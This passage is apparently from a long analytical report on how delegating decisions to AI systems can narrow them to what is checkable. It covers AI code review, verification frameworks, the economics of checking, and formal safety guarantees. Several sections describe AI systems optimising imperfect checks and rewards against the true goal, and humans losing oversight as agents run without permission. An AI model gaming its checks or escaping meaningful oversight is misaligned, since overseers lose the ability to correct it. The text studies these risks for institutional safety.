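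The claim that firms will stop valuing what tests omit is therefore still a conjecture. The company did create the conditions for it by setting a target for the number of merged pull requests, which recorded the extra output but not the decline in human comments. However, the AI reviewers that took over much of the work can go beyond running tests and object to a confusing name or a clumsy design, so the company may have delegated this judgment without abandoning it. If so, it has to trust the AI reviewers, and He and colleagues note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate them.

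Firms might also have good reasons to care less about some of these qualities. METR suggests that documentation and tidy formatting could matter less when AI systems do the programming, because they remember more and type faster than people, though it thinks this somewhat unlikely. A team that relaxes its standards after discussing the question has simplified its decision deliberately, but the decision has narrowed if reviewers stop asking about readability because 40 more changes are waiting. One group advises companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

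## Proposals to delegate only what can be verified

Programmers had automated tests long before they had AI agents, so they could check the agents' work from the start. Most other work has no such tests. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind propose delegating such work safely by deciding how to check each task before handing it over. They expect millions of specialised AI agents to hire one another, and sometimes people, through online markets. An agent that wins a job there may be incompetent or dishonest, and whoever hired it may know very little about it.

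### Contract-first decomposition

The three researchers call their rule contract-first decomposition. The delegator, which may be a person or an AI agent, works through these steps:

1. It asks whether a precise check exists for the result of the task. If so, the task is ready to delegate.
2. If the result is too subjective, too costly or too complex to verify, it splits the task into smaller ones.
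3. It repeats the first two steps until every remaining task fits an available check, such as a formal proof or an automated test.
4. It writes a contract for each task, listing the evidence that the solver must supply.
5. Solvers bid for the tasks, and any solver that can't produce the evidence has to decline.
6. When the evidence passes the check, the contract releases the payment.

One sample contract requires a signed log of test results and a cryptographic proof that a particular program ran correctly. The delegator can check such a proof even if the solver has to keep the underlying data secret.

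Splitting works well when a task is hard to verify only because checking it is complex or takes a lot of work. If 10,000 invoices are too many for one auditor, a hundred auditors can check a hundred each, and the whole set is correct if every invoice is. Similarly, a mathematician can break a long proof into short lemmas. The Dean's housing list is acceptable exactly when every pair of students on it is.

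For a subjective task, an answer that passes the check on every part doesn't necessarily meet the standard for the original task. The delegator needs to know that it does. Contract-first decomposition ensures that each part has a check, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that passing all the checks is enough to meet that standard. The framework does hold an agent responsible for assembling its subcontractors' results, but whoever checks the assembled answer faces the same difficulty that led to the task being split.

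### Splitting the clinic question

Suppose the health authority delegates its choice of site to an agent that follows this rule. Cost and travel time already have checks, but there is no check for "Will the community use it?", so the agent splits it into three questions. The table gives invented answers for site B, which had the highest sum of checkable and judged scores, and site D, the empty floor in the police barracks.

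| Question | Check | Site B | Site D |
|---|---|---|---|
| What share of surveyed residents say they would use a clinic there? | Recount the forms and call back twenty people | 58% | 61% |
| How far away is the nearest bus stop? | Measure it on a map | 400 m | 50 m |
| How many patients a month did the last health post nearby see? | Add up the attendance register | 310 | 420 |

Every figure is correct, and D is ahead on all three, but the nurse still expects almost nobody to go there. She knows that the interviewers came from the health authority, that people who distrust officials didn't open their doors, and that the register near D dates from before the police moved in. Stricter checks would catch a forged survey form, but they would not reveal any of this.

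If B had been ahead on one measure, the agent would also have had to decide how much each measure counts. It could use a formula whose arithmetic a clerk could check, but somebody would have to choose the weights. The later hamlet scores in Vietnam had the same weakness.

There are better ways to split the question. The authority could check whether these three measures predicted how many patients came to forty earlier clinics. That would test the link between the parts and the original question, though it would be weak evidence about barracks if none of the forty clinics was in one. Or the authority could park a mobile clinic at each site for a month and count the patients. Under the framework, the delegator compares several proposed splits by their likely success, cost and duration. A survey, a map and an old register would probably rank first, because they are cheap, quick and almost certain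 to produce an answer.

### What the framework leaves to people

Elsewhere *Intelligent AI Delegation* is more cautious than its rule. One example it gives of a highly subjective task is designing a compelling logo, which typically requires a person to say what they value and respond to successive drafts. It says open-ended research needs either a highly trusted solver or expensive oversight. The delegator can also reserve parts of a task for people if AI agents are unreliable or unavailable, or if the field requires human oversight. If the authority's rules required a person to estimate expected use, the agent would send that question to someone like the nurse.

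But difficulty of verification is not one of those reasons, because under the rule a task that is hard to verify is split again. The nurse therefore gets the question only if someone has already decided that it needs a person. Even then, every objective delegated under the framework should be "inherently verifiable", so her contract might require evidence that she can't supply.

The three researchers expect some checks to fail, because people can disagree about a subjective task even with a precise scoring guide, and errors may come to light long after a task is complete. So the solver pays a deposit before starting, and the client has a fixed period in which to challenge the result by putting up a matching sum. If an automatic procedure can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. An error found later still damages the solver's reputation. These are sensible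 protections against bad work, but they don't help much when good work answers the wrong question. If the clinic at D stood empty, the surveyor would rightly keep both the deposit and the reputation, because every figure in the survey was correct.

Another of the framework's mechanisms could worsen the problem. Several agents answer the same question, and those who give the majority answer share a reward. This works for calculations, because agents who expect the others to calculate correctly have good reason to do the same. But if four agents have only the three figures for site D and a fifth knows what the nurse knows, the fifth would lose money by saying that nobody will come.

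The ethical part of the paper comes closer to the problem, warning that people may approve automated suggestions without examining them and so keep authority over a decision in name only. To prevent this, it recommends that the system ask for a written justification or a manual step when uncertainty is high, but let routine decisions through, because people who receive too many requests start approving them by habit. The paper also suggests that experts explain their judgments in detail or describe in advance how a decision might fail, and that people keep doing some work that AI could do, to maintain their skills.

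An official who had to describe how site D might fail could well think of the police. But the system might never ask her to, because it asks for more thought when it detects uncertainty, and it is unlikely to detect much when three verified figures all favour D.

### Keeping AI away from what nobody can verify

Bara (2026), in *HAIF*, restricts AI on tasks that are hard to verify instead of splitting them. HAIF, the Human–AI Integration Framework, is meant for teams that use AI in their daily work. The team rates each task on how well defined it is, how easily someone can verify the result, how serious an error would be, and how well AI has done on similar tasks. A table then converts the ratings into one of five arrangements:

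| Arrangement | Who does what |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | A person does the work with some help from AI |
| Tier 2 | AI produces the result and a person reviews all of it |
| Tier 3 | AI produces the results and people check a sample |
| Tier 4 | AI works independently within set limits, with periodic audits |
| AI-restricted | The team keeps AI out of the task |

A task that is hard to verify stays in Tier 1 if an error would do little or moderate harm, and becomes AI-restricted if an error would be serious. In the clinic example, the nurse would estimate how much the clinic would be used without consulting AI, while AI could look up land prices for someone to review. This keeps her judgment in the decision, but she gives up any help AI could offer with the hardest part, such as a list of reasons people avoid clinics.

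But HAIF rates tasks as the team has written them. If the official writes "rank the sites by cost and travel time", the task is well defined and easy to verify, so AI can do it, but the official has left out trust before anyone rates the task.

Another of Bara's suggestions might help at that earlier stage. He concedes that HAIF doesn't fit someone who works out a strategy with a chatbot over forty exchanges, because there is no single output to verify. He advises that person to stop every 25 to 30 minutes and say, without AI's help, what they have decided and why. An official who did this while drafting her request might notice that she had stopped asking where residents would go for treatment.

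HAIF has had no field trial, so the case for it over contract-first decomposition rests on its design, with no results yet to support it. Bara describes its thresholds as estimates. He expects some teams to ignore HAIF under pressure and points out that oversight becomes harder to justify as AI gets better. A team in a hurry could also rate a task as easier to verify than it is.

### How much a worker will delegate and check

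Rules like these still depend on what people find worth their while. Lingxiao Huang, Wenyang Xiao and Nisheeth Vishnoi work this out for a single worker in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*. If she delegates a task and finds an error in the AI's answer, she does the task again herself. The chance of success is

p = (1 − d) × h + d × a + d × (1 − a) × c × h

Here d is the probability that she delegates, h is her own chance of success, a is the AI's, and c is the share of the AI's errors that she catches. The three terms cover her doing the task herself, the AI getting it right, and her correcting the AI's error.

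In the paper's illustration, her own chance of success, h, is 0.75 and the AI's, a, is 0.65. If she always delegates and catches half of the AI's errors, the chance of success is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.5 × 0.75, or about 0.78. Delegating therefore improves the result, even though the AI is worse at the task than she is, as long as she catches more than about 38 per cent of its errors. The formula assumes that she never rejects a correct answer.

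The worker and her employer don't value the result equally. In the same illustration, success is worth 8 to her and failure costs her 6. Her employer gains 14 from a success, loses 12 from a failure and bears the equivalent of 30 per cent of her costs. Suppose that doing the task herself costs her 2.5 and that a check which catches half of the errors costs 0.5. The payoffs, including the cost of redoing tasks, are:

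| What the worker does | Chance of success | Payoff to worker | Payoff to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the task herself | 0.75 | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Delegates without checking | 0.65 | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches half of the errors | 0.78 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Here both of them do best if she delegates and checks. But if the check cost her more than 1.4, and no cheaper check would catch any errors, she would skip it. She would still delegate, because her payoff would be 3.1 rather than the 2.0 she would get by not delegating, but her employer's payoff would fall from the original 6.75 to 4.9. She could do this without over-trusting the AI, since she knows the odds and is acting in her own interest.

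This is a useful account of why checking disappears, but it can't represent narrowing. In the main model, success either happens or doesn't, and the institution's definition of it is taken as given. Suppose the health authority replaces "a site that serves the district well" with "the cheapest and most central site". The AI might now be right 95 per cent of the time, and a worker with a map might catch 90 per cent of its errors. The chance of success would rise to 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.75, or about 0.98.

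By the formula, this is a large improvement on 0.78. But the formula doesn't account for whether the answers that pass as successes are sites that serve the district well. If only half of them are, the authority's real chance of getting such a site is about 0.49, which is worse than delegating the original question without any check.

The authority could instead define success as meeting its full criterion. It would then need to know what share of the AI's unsuitable sites the worker catches, including sites that residents would avoid. Nobody could measure that share until some of the clinics had been open for a few years.

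### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem of costly checking to the whole economy. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can act with broad autonomy across many tasks. They compare what it costs to automate each task with what it costs a person to verify the result. Automation becomes cheaper as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of verification depends on people:

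cost to verify = wage × time until the truth is known ÷ the verifier's experience

Suppose a verifier earns $400 a day and has one unit of experience. Verifying a land price that she can confirm in a day costs $400. If it takes 1,000 days to learn the true attendance, verifying expected use costs $400,000. The whole period counts in the model, even though she doesn't work throughout it, because she remains liable for an error that nobody can yet see. At the same wage, a verifier with ten times her experience would reduce the cost to $40,000 because she could foresee more of the outcome.

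The measurability gap is the share of tasks that AI can do for less than a person's wage, minus the share that people can afford to verify. Suppose an economy has ten tasks. AI can do eight of them cheaply, and people can afford to verify five, including four of those eight. The gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, but the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply and nobody can afford to verify is 0.4. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say that the danger comes from the tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify.

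They predict that firms will use AI for those tasks anyway, because a firm keeps the savings while others bear much of the risk. They call the result "counterfeit utility", meaning output that satisfies a measurable target but not what people wanted. They also warn against relying on AI to verify AI, since systems that share assumptions can share blind spots, which is a good reason to distrust a majority vote among similar agents.

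Much of this is argument, and the equations state the assumptions without testing them. The simplified core model assumes that the cost of automating any task falls in proportion to effective computing power. Its conclusion that AI can do every task cheaply, given enough computing power, depends on that assumption. The model also takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given.

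Most of the supporting figures don't measure what it costs to verify AI's work or whether that cost is falling. Murray's *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* reports two that the researchers cite. AI coding tools went from solving 4.4 per cent of a set of programming problems to 71.7 per cent in a year, and employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16 per cent. The first figure shows that AI became more capable, and the second suggests that firms hired fewer beginners. The software company whose output outgrew its reviewers' capacity is more direct evidence, but it is a single company, and its revert rate did not rise.

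Narrowing is also a problem for the model. It calculates harm as (1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × the amount of work AI agents do, where alignment means how closely the agents follow human intent. With alignment of 0.9 and a verified share of 0.6, harm equals 4 per cent of the work. Catalini and colleagues propose limiting this harm, which would let a firm use more agents as its verified share rises.

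Suppose the firm restates its tasks until people can verify 90 per cent of the output. The formula then gives a harm of 1 per cent, and the same limit allows four times as many agents. If the restated tasks follow human intent less closely, alignment should fall. But in the model, drift from human intent comes from the measurability gap, which narrowing the tasks reduces.

Catalini and colleagues partly anticipate this. They treat a fully codified check, such as a unit test, as part of doing the task, and use "verification" only for checking what the metrics miss. On that definition, measuring the distance to a bus stop doesn't count as verifying that people will use a clinic. A manager who wanted permission to use more agents would still have an incentive to count it.

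### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want mathematical proof that an AI system is safe, especially if the system is highly autonomous or people use it where safety is critical. Their approach has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
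- A verifier produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a collision is below one in a million. This is more than testing can provide, but it always depends on the world model and the specification.

For the clinic, the world model might contain land prices, roads and homes. The specification might require a site within the budget that 95 per cent of residents can reach in half an hour. A verifier could correctly prove that site D meets this requirement. To rule D out, somebody would have to add residents' avoidance of the police to the world model, and a requirement that enough residents use the clinic to the specification. The proof would then depend on an estimate of how many people would enter a police barracks, which is the judgment that the authority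 could not verify in the first place.

Andrew Dickson makes a broader objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof holds for a system of symbols and gives no strong guarantee about the physical world, and that many of the threats people fear most from AI involve processes too complex to model in enough detail, such as how a new virus would affect the human body. The drone software that Cook came across had this problem on a small scale, because its guarantee held only for idealised flight.

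The objection is strong against promises of general safety, but weaker for a machine with a limited job. Engineers can describe how a lift moves much better than they can describe residents' trust, and a proof that the lift's doors stay shut between floors would be useful. A safety specification also only has to rule out unacceptable outcomes, which is easier than stating everything that would make one site better than another.

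Writing the specification down also lets a board read it before the system runs and ask why it doesn't mention whether people will come. But the board might miss the omission too, just as the students Bond, Carlson and Keeney studied missed many of their own objectives.

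## What the cases share and where they differ

In each case, someone wanted a way to check a decision, and an important consideration was lost or at risk of being lost. The table leaves out the psychological experiments because nobody in them had to check anyone else's work.

| Case | Who wanted the check | What dropped out | Was the check sound? | Did anyone choose the omission? | What exposed it |
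|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam War | McNamara, who doubted his reports | Villagers' loyalties | Body counts no, hamlet security grades fairly | No sign that anyone did | Memoirs and journalism, mostly later |
| Orme Dam | Congress, through a 1969 law | The Yavapai's refusal to trade their land at any price | Yes, if one accepts a common scale | Analysts chose the scale, probably without seeing an omission | The Yavapai |
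| Air-pollution rules | The White House, which asks for costs and benefits | The dollar value of cleaner air | No, the totals were one-sided | Yes, though EPA denies that it thinks health unimportant | EPA's own announcement |
| Stafford Hospital | The Department of Health | Feeding, washing and other basic nursing | Partly, since some staff apparently fabricated records | No | Patients' families and a high mortality ratio |
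| Bail | Courts and reformers who doubted judges' predictions | What jail does to defendants and their families | Fairly, as a prediction | Depends on whether the county debated its formula | Researchers' experiments |
| Humanities grants | DOGE, if it wanted a check at all | Scholarly merit | No | Largely, since officials wanted cancellations | A lawsuit |
| AI-written code | Maintainers and software firms | Readability, and whether anyone wants the change | Partly, since maintainers would reject about half of what passed | Unclear | METR's comparison |
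| Contract-first decomposition | Anyone who hires an unknown agent | Whether the parts answer the original question | Yes, part by part | It is still a proposal | Nothing yet |

Some of these cases involved sound checks, so bad checking is not what they share. Bail scores predict missed hearings fairly well, and waits in English hospitals did fall. The people in charge also had different aims. At the EPA and DOGE, the omission helped officials reach an outcome they already favoured. McNamara and the directors at Stafford overlooked something that would have served their own aims.

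EPA announced its own omission, but the other institutions mostly learned of theirs from people whose knowledge the check did not use, such as patients' relatives and the Yavapai.

The table can't show how often narrowing happens. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) reports that critics accused his work on auditing of "sampling on the dependent variable", which means studying only cases where the effect occurred. The same objection applies here, since Stafford is famous because its care was terrible, and there was no public inquiry into hospitals whose boards monitored the four-hour limit while also making sure that patients ate.

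### Four ways to lose a consideration

An institution can leave a consideration out, as the official did when she asked for a clinic site based on cost and travel time. The nine factors in the Public Safety Assessment also include nothing about a defendant's children. Every figure in the file may be correct, but nothing in the file shows that a consideration is missing.

Narrowing a decision to what can be checked can also replace a consideration with a proxy. *Transparency is Surveillance*, by Nguyen, gives an example from the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry. The US State Department rates countries on how well they reduce sex trafficking, which it measures by arrests and convictions. But poverty fuels trafficking, so a government that creates decent jobs may have fewer traffickers to convict and get a worse rating as a result. A proxy is harder to notice than an omission because the report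 still appears to cover the consideration.

Splitting a consideration into parts can lose it even if every part is relevant. The survey, the bus stop and the old attendance register at site D were all relevant to whether residents would come, but together they led to the wrong answer. The health authority would also have had three verified figures to reassure it, instead of the one a proxy would have provided.

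Finally, an institution may stop taking up decisions that it can't check. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) gives the example of American law schools, drawing on research by Michael Sauder and Wendy Espeland, who also studied the Orme Dam. Law schools used to pursue different missions, such as academic research or serving poor communities nearby. Then the magazine *US News & World Report* began to rank them by a formula based mostly on students' grades, test scores and later employment. Schools that kept to a mission outside the formula fell in the rankings and soon lost donations and applicants. Most schools have since abandoned their original missions. This loss is the hardest to see afterwards, because a school that no longer considers how to serve its neighbours leaves no bad decision about them to review.

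A better-known list of four, by Manheim and Garrabrant, explains instead why a measure and a goal diverge under pressure. According to *Embedded Agency* (2019), they distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial versions of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Their list is less useful for explaining what happens to a mission that nobody measures or pursues any more.

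### Reasons that outsiders cannot assess

Porter traced the Army engineers' calculations to outsiders' distrust. Nguyen turns this kind of history into a general argument about experts whose work is open to public assessment:

1. Such experts have to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Many of their actual reasons are not available to non-experts.
3. They therefore come under pressure to offer reasons that non-experts can assess.
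4. This pressure distorts, to varying degrees, what they say and what they do.

The first premise can hold even if the public is intelligent, because nobody can master more than a small fraction of what people know. A nuclear physicist, for example, may know little about farming. Overseers who have the knowledge may lack the time, as the reviewers at the software company did when pull requests tripled.

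The argument depends mainly on the second premise. Some reasons are explicit but take training to assess, such as a statistician's objection to how someone analysed the data. Others are tacit. Nguyen mentions a paediatrician who can tell at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact. The nurse who gave site B a 7 also had tacit reasons.

But an expert who can't explain a reason may not have a good one, as the research Meehl began comparing experts with formulas suggests. This is a serious problem for Nguyen's argument when experts are predicting something that others can later observe. It matters much less when they know what is worth aiming at, which he also counts as expertise, because no study of predictive accuracy could show, for example, that a law school was wrong to serve its neighbourhood.

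The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in 2002 that transparency leads people to hide their real reasons. Nguyen thinks that it can also change what they do, and he distinguishes three responses. Suppose the nurse chooses the clinic site, but has to justify her choice to a board that can check only cost and travel time:

- **Deception.** She chooses B because residents would use it, and writes that it has good bus connections. B has the highest sum of checkable and judged scores, 14.
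- **Limitation.** The board accepts only sites that score at least 8 on cost and travel time. She picks the one that residents would use most, which is A, with a sum of 11.
- **Guidance.** She adopts the board's criterion as her own and picks D, which has the highest checkable score and a sum of 9.5.

The nurse chose the best site when her file was dishonest. According to Nguyen, when overseers can check an expert's stated reasons independently, she has a harder time deceiving them and has to limit her actions instead. So a better check can lead to a worse choice, even when nobody has gamed it and every statement in the file is true. How much worse the choice is depends on the standard. If the board had accepted any site that scored at least 6, the nurse could have chosen B honestly.

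An AI system that developers train only to pass the check starts at guidance, which the nurse reaches only later. It has no earlier practice of choosing sites well to continue in private, unless its training also rewarded something other than passing the check.

People who aren't experts can also have reasons that outsiders can't assess. Nguyen calls a reason "intimate" if only members of a community can grasp its full force, because it depends on experience they share. The Yavapai had intimate reasons for refusing to sell. The Bureau's analysts could record the attachment to the land as a social effect, but recording it did not make them feel how much it mattered.

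Some work avoids the problem because it has what Nguyen calls a litmus test, a result that non-experts can recognise as success, such as a bridge that stays up. But non-experts can also pick a bad test without realising it. Donors long judged charities by how little they spent on overheads, which pushed some charities to employ too few people to do their work well. People can also give an activity a litmus test by redefining it. Nguyen's example is health, which is hard to judge until a fitness coach treats it as weight loss. He considers this perhaps the worst outcome, because the public can then correctly identify experts, but only in the redefined activity.

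### Value capture and the audit society

The nurse could choose D while still believing that trust matters more. What may happen to her beliefs over time is the subject of Nguyen's work on value capture. In an interview that Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026) quotes, he describes people with rich and subtle values who meet a simplified, usually quantified version, after which "the simplified version takes over". The definition in Nguyen's article has three parts:

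1. An agent has values that are rich, subtle or still forming.
2. The agent's surroundings, often an institution, present an explicit and usually simplified expression of some value.
3. That expression, unmodified, comes to dominate the agent's practical reasoning in that area.

The agent can be a group, such as a government. When the United Nations began ranking countries by quality of life, the committee behind the index warned in a long report that the ranking was a gross oversimplification. Governments largely ignored the report and became intensely concerned with their rank, although no concrete reward depended on it. Managers in the English hospitals, by contrast, could lose their jobs.

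Nguyen also describes a version he calls application capture. An academic still says that she cares about truth and wisdom, but she uses citations to judge whether each of her articles achieves them. This is very close to narrowing, and it explains how a hospital board could sincerely put patients first in its documents while discussing the four-hour limit in its meetings. Using a simple measure is not value capture if people regularly ask whether it still serves the richer aim, and deliberate simplification requires much the same of a board.

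The evidence that metrics change what people value is weaker than the evidence that they change what people do. Espeland and Sauder concluded from online discussions that most prospective law students cared about the rankings for their own sake. But employers care about the rankings too, so a student who only wanted a job would have reason to talk about them in the same way. As Nguyen acknowledges, the lost donations are enough to explain the law schools' behaviour without a change in values.

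Michael Power (1999) made a related argument in *The Audit Society*, that political demands for accountability had led organisations to formalise their performance so that it could be "made auditable", often with harmful side effects. Auditors rarely have time to watch the work, so they examine records and control systems, which organisations build for that purpose. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, Power (2019) offers an explanation of why this persists even though the people involved complain about it. Staff who produce an audit trail every year come to treat what it records as the plain facts of performance, and they extend the same routine to new areas without being required to.

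This account of how a measure can outlast the distrust that produced it is plausible but mostly theoretical. In *The audit society*, an essay reviewing his own book, Power (2000) conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support.

### What the same demand brings to light

Secret reasons can also be bad ones. Congressmen suspected the Army engineers of favouring some districts, the American advisers held prejudices about Vietnamese villagers, and some New York judges made mistaken predictions. Without some outside check, the engineers, advisers and judges could all have appealed to experience that others did not share.

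Nguyen calls transparency a form of surveillance but thinks it is sometimes necessary, especially when the people being watched are likely to be corrupt or biased and the overseers are careful. It does the most harm when skilled, well-meaning people answer to careless overseers. He admits that transparency seems sensible to him when he is the overseer and intrusive when others oversee him. But an outsider often can't tell whether the people she oversees are corrupt or biased, or skilled and well-meaning, because favouritism and subtle judgment look alike to her.

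He argues that outsiders have a stronger claim to inspect experts whose expertise doesn't cover the whole task. The developers of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, had to decide whether to use data on income and class, which would make its predictions more accurate but could lead to harsher sentences for poorer people. They were experts on algorithms, not fairness, so it made sense for others to examine that choice. The same reasoning applies to whoever sets a county's bail formula, but it gives outsiders much less reason to overrule the Yavapai about what their land meant to them.

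Measurement can also protect a consideration that nobody used to record. Power argues that accounting for a value can make it visible within an organisation and give managers something to act on. If Stafford Hospital had counted untouched meals, its board would have had to discuss whether patients were being fed. The count would quite possibly have been a poor proxy for good nursing, but the board had no better one.

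### What a stronger solver adds

Everything described so far could happen with a human solver who looks at a handful of options. An AI system can look at thousands, which changes the effect of leaving something out.

Each option has a checkable merit, c, and a judged merit, j. We assume that both follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is −0.5. An option one unit above average on c is then, on average, half a unit below average on j. The solver examines a number of options and returns the one with the highest c. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* collects methods for finding the expected value of that score. The rest of the table follows from that value.

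| Expected value | Best of 8 | Best of 100 | Best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable merit, c | 1.42 | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Judged merit, j | −0.71 | −1.25 | −1.93 |
| Total if both count equally, c + j | 0.71 | 1.25 | 1.93 |
| Total if j counts three times as much, c + 3j | −0.71 | −1.25 | −1.93 |
| The same total, if the solver could choose by c + 3j | 3.77 | 6.63 | 10.19 |

If the two merits count equally, more search still improves the choice, but only half as much as it would if the choice were made by the total. If j counts three times as much as c, more search makes the choice worse. The average option has a total of 0, so a site picked at random would, on average, beat the site with the highest c out of 8, and would beat the one with the highest c out of 10,000 by more. The expected total is c × (1 − w/2), where w is the weight on j, so more search stops helping when w reaches 2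 and does harm above that.

If c and j are uncorrelated, j stays at 0 however long the solver searches, and the total rises with c. The institution misses only the extra gain from choosing by the full criterion, but that gain grows with the number of options. If j counts three times as much as c, choosing by c from 100 options gives a total of 2.51, while choosing by the full criterion would give 7.93. With 10,000 options, the totals are 3.85 and 12.18. If c and j tend to rise together, searching for one also improves the other.

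Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) prove a more general result for bell curves in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. Raising a measure keeps raising the true goal as long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy between the two. They call this case "benign", although the measure becomes less and less useful for telling the top-scoring options apart. In the triple-weight example, the goal c + 3j has a variance of 7 and the discrepancy has a variance of 9, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

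If the discrepancies between the measure and the goal follow a bell curve, more search either always helps or always hurts. Real discrepancies may have heavy tails, meaning that very large ones are far more common than under a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the measure can then become negatively correlated with the goal among the highest scorers, so it is better to stop searching early. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a stage where further optimisation is useless from one where it does harm. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Karwowski, Bai and colleagues trained systems on imperfect rewards in a wide range of simulated environments, and often found that performance on the true objective fell after a critical point. The police barracks at site D is the kind of extreme option that a short search would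 probably miss.

The sign of the correlation differs between the cases. METR's small first study suggests a correlation near zero between passing the tests and having good documentation and formatting. Shorter waits and better care seem to have gone together in many English hospitals, but they competed for the same doctors at the eye department that delayed its follow-up appointments. An institution can't tell from the checkable scores alone which of these situations it is in. To estimate the correlation, it would need to score at least a sample of options on j, which it has stopped asking about.

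## Detecting and resisting the loss of judgment

An institution that chooses by checkable scores has to look beyond those scores to learn what it has stopped considering, for example by reading its old files or asking the people its decisions affect. There is little direct evidence on how well such methods detect narrowing, and each has blind spots, but most cost far less than a mistake such as opening a clinic that nobody visits.

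### Comparing reasons before and after

Suppose the health authority has kept its memos on the last twenty sites it chose before using an AI system and the first twenty it chose with one. Two people who wrote none of the memos remove the dates and list the reasons in each. If 14 of the earlier memos discuss whether residents would use the site and only 3 of the later ones do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The board can then check whether anyone decided at a meeting that expected use no longer mattered. If it finds no such meeting, the decision has probably narrowed.

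The readers should count a reason only if it ruled a site out or moved it up or down the ranking. Otherwise the loss could go unnoticed if a language model drafts the memos and adds a sentence about community trust to every one. The comparison also works only if officials used to write their reasons down. If an experienced official always considered trust but never mentioned it, the readers won't notice when it is no longer considered.

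### Deciding a sample again

A more direct test is to pick past decisions at random and have people make them again using the full criterion. If a share p of all decisions would change, a sample of n decisions includes at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 10 per cent of choices would change, a sample of thirty cases has a probability of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, of including at least one of them. If only 5 per cent would change, the probability falls to 79 per cent, and the institution needs 59 cases to reach 95 per cent. Thirty cases without a change therefore suggest that the rate is below about 10 per cent, not that it is zero.

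One reviewer's disagreement with the original choice doesn't prove narrowing, because people disagree even when they use the same criterion, as METR's maintainers did when they reviewed human-written code. To allow for this, the institution could randomly give half of its reviewers the whole case file and the other half only the checkable figures. Suppose the reviewers with only the figures disagree with the original choice in 12 cases out of 100, and those with the whole file in 27. Ordinary disagreement would account for roughly 12 of the 27, and considerations outside the figures for the other 15. This comparison needs far more than thirty cases.

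Reviewers should also decide before they see what the AI system chose. In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and say whether each person was a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. They labelled some biographies alone and others with an AI prediction above the text. When the prediction was wrong, people who saw it gave that wrong answer more often than people who worked alone, even with biographies that people found easy.

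A bigger worry is that the reviewers may have narrowed too. Someone who has approved sites by cost and travel time for three years may sincerely try to use the full criterion and think of nothing else. If reviewers notice only some of the choices that should change, the sample has to be larger. The figures below assume that 10 per cent should change:

| Share of these choices that reviewers notice | Chance that 30 cases show at least one | Cases needed for a 95% chance |
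|---|---|---|
| All | 96% | 29 |
| Half | 79% | 59 |
| A fifth | 45% | 149 |
| None | 0% | No number is enough |

In the situation described in the last row, the institution could re-decide every past case and find only that it still agrees with its earlier decisions. The directors at Stafford might likewise have endorsed their own priorities again. So at least some reviewers should come from outside the procedure, such as retired staff or people from another authority.

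Sampling suits bail hearings, grants and code, where there are many decisions. An authority that chooses two clinic sites a year would need almost thirty years to accumulate 59 decisions. It would do better to have someone decide each one again before building starts.

Some work can't be redone without AI. *Atria Dawn* (2026) describes how a team used AI agents to help develop an AI model of that name. Participants rated 151 of 455 completed AI-assisted tasks, about a third, as infeasible without AI given the same scope and resources. People could still judge whether such a task had been worth doing, but only by relying on the agents' work.

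### Complaints, logs and abandoned questions

People affected by a decision often know what the check missed, as the Yavapai and the patients' families at Stafford did. An institution can ask them. The question should be open, such as "What did we not take into account?", because a form with boxes for cost and waiting time will only collect answers about those. The people who decide should read the actual answers, rather than only general themes, which were all that Stafford's board received.

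The authority would also have to find people who stayed away from its clinics, since a waiting-room survey reaches only those who came. Even then, the people who answer may be unusually angry or have something to gain, so their answers are poor evidence of how often a problem matters, though they are good evidence of what somebody overlooked.

A log of who makes which decisions can show whether people are handing over the choice of criteria. *Atria Dawn* analysed 769 task records from 56 participants, separating who proposed an option from who chose it. People made the final choice in 93.4 per cent of decisions about goals or scope and 81.9 per cent of decisions about acceptance criteria, the conditions that a piece of work must meet. For methods, the most common pattern was that an agent proposed an option and a person chose it (55.4 per cent of decisions).

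These figures come from the model's developer and rest on participants' reports of their own work, so they may overstate how much control people had. Still, any institution could keep such a log, and a steady fall in the share of criteria set by people would be an early warning.

The log would not have shown that the official who asked for a clinic site left out trust, because she set the goal and the criterion herself. A useful log therefore also needs a column where whoever writes a criterion notes what it leaves out and why.

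A final choice can also become a formality. Among 22 participants followed for four weeks in *Atria Dawn*, the median number of agent actions for each human prompt rose from 11.0 to 28.5. Human decisions thus rested on more agent work, and *Atria Dawn* warns that researchers could become reviewers "who can only say 'yes'". Many participants had also let agents run without asking permission, so that long jobs wouldn't stall. The paper concedes that convenience, rather than a deliberate decision, set the limits of the agents' authority.

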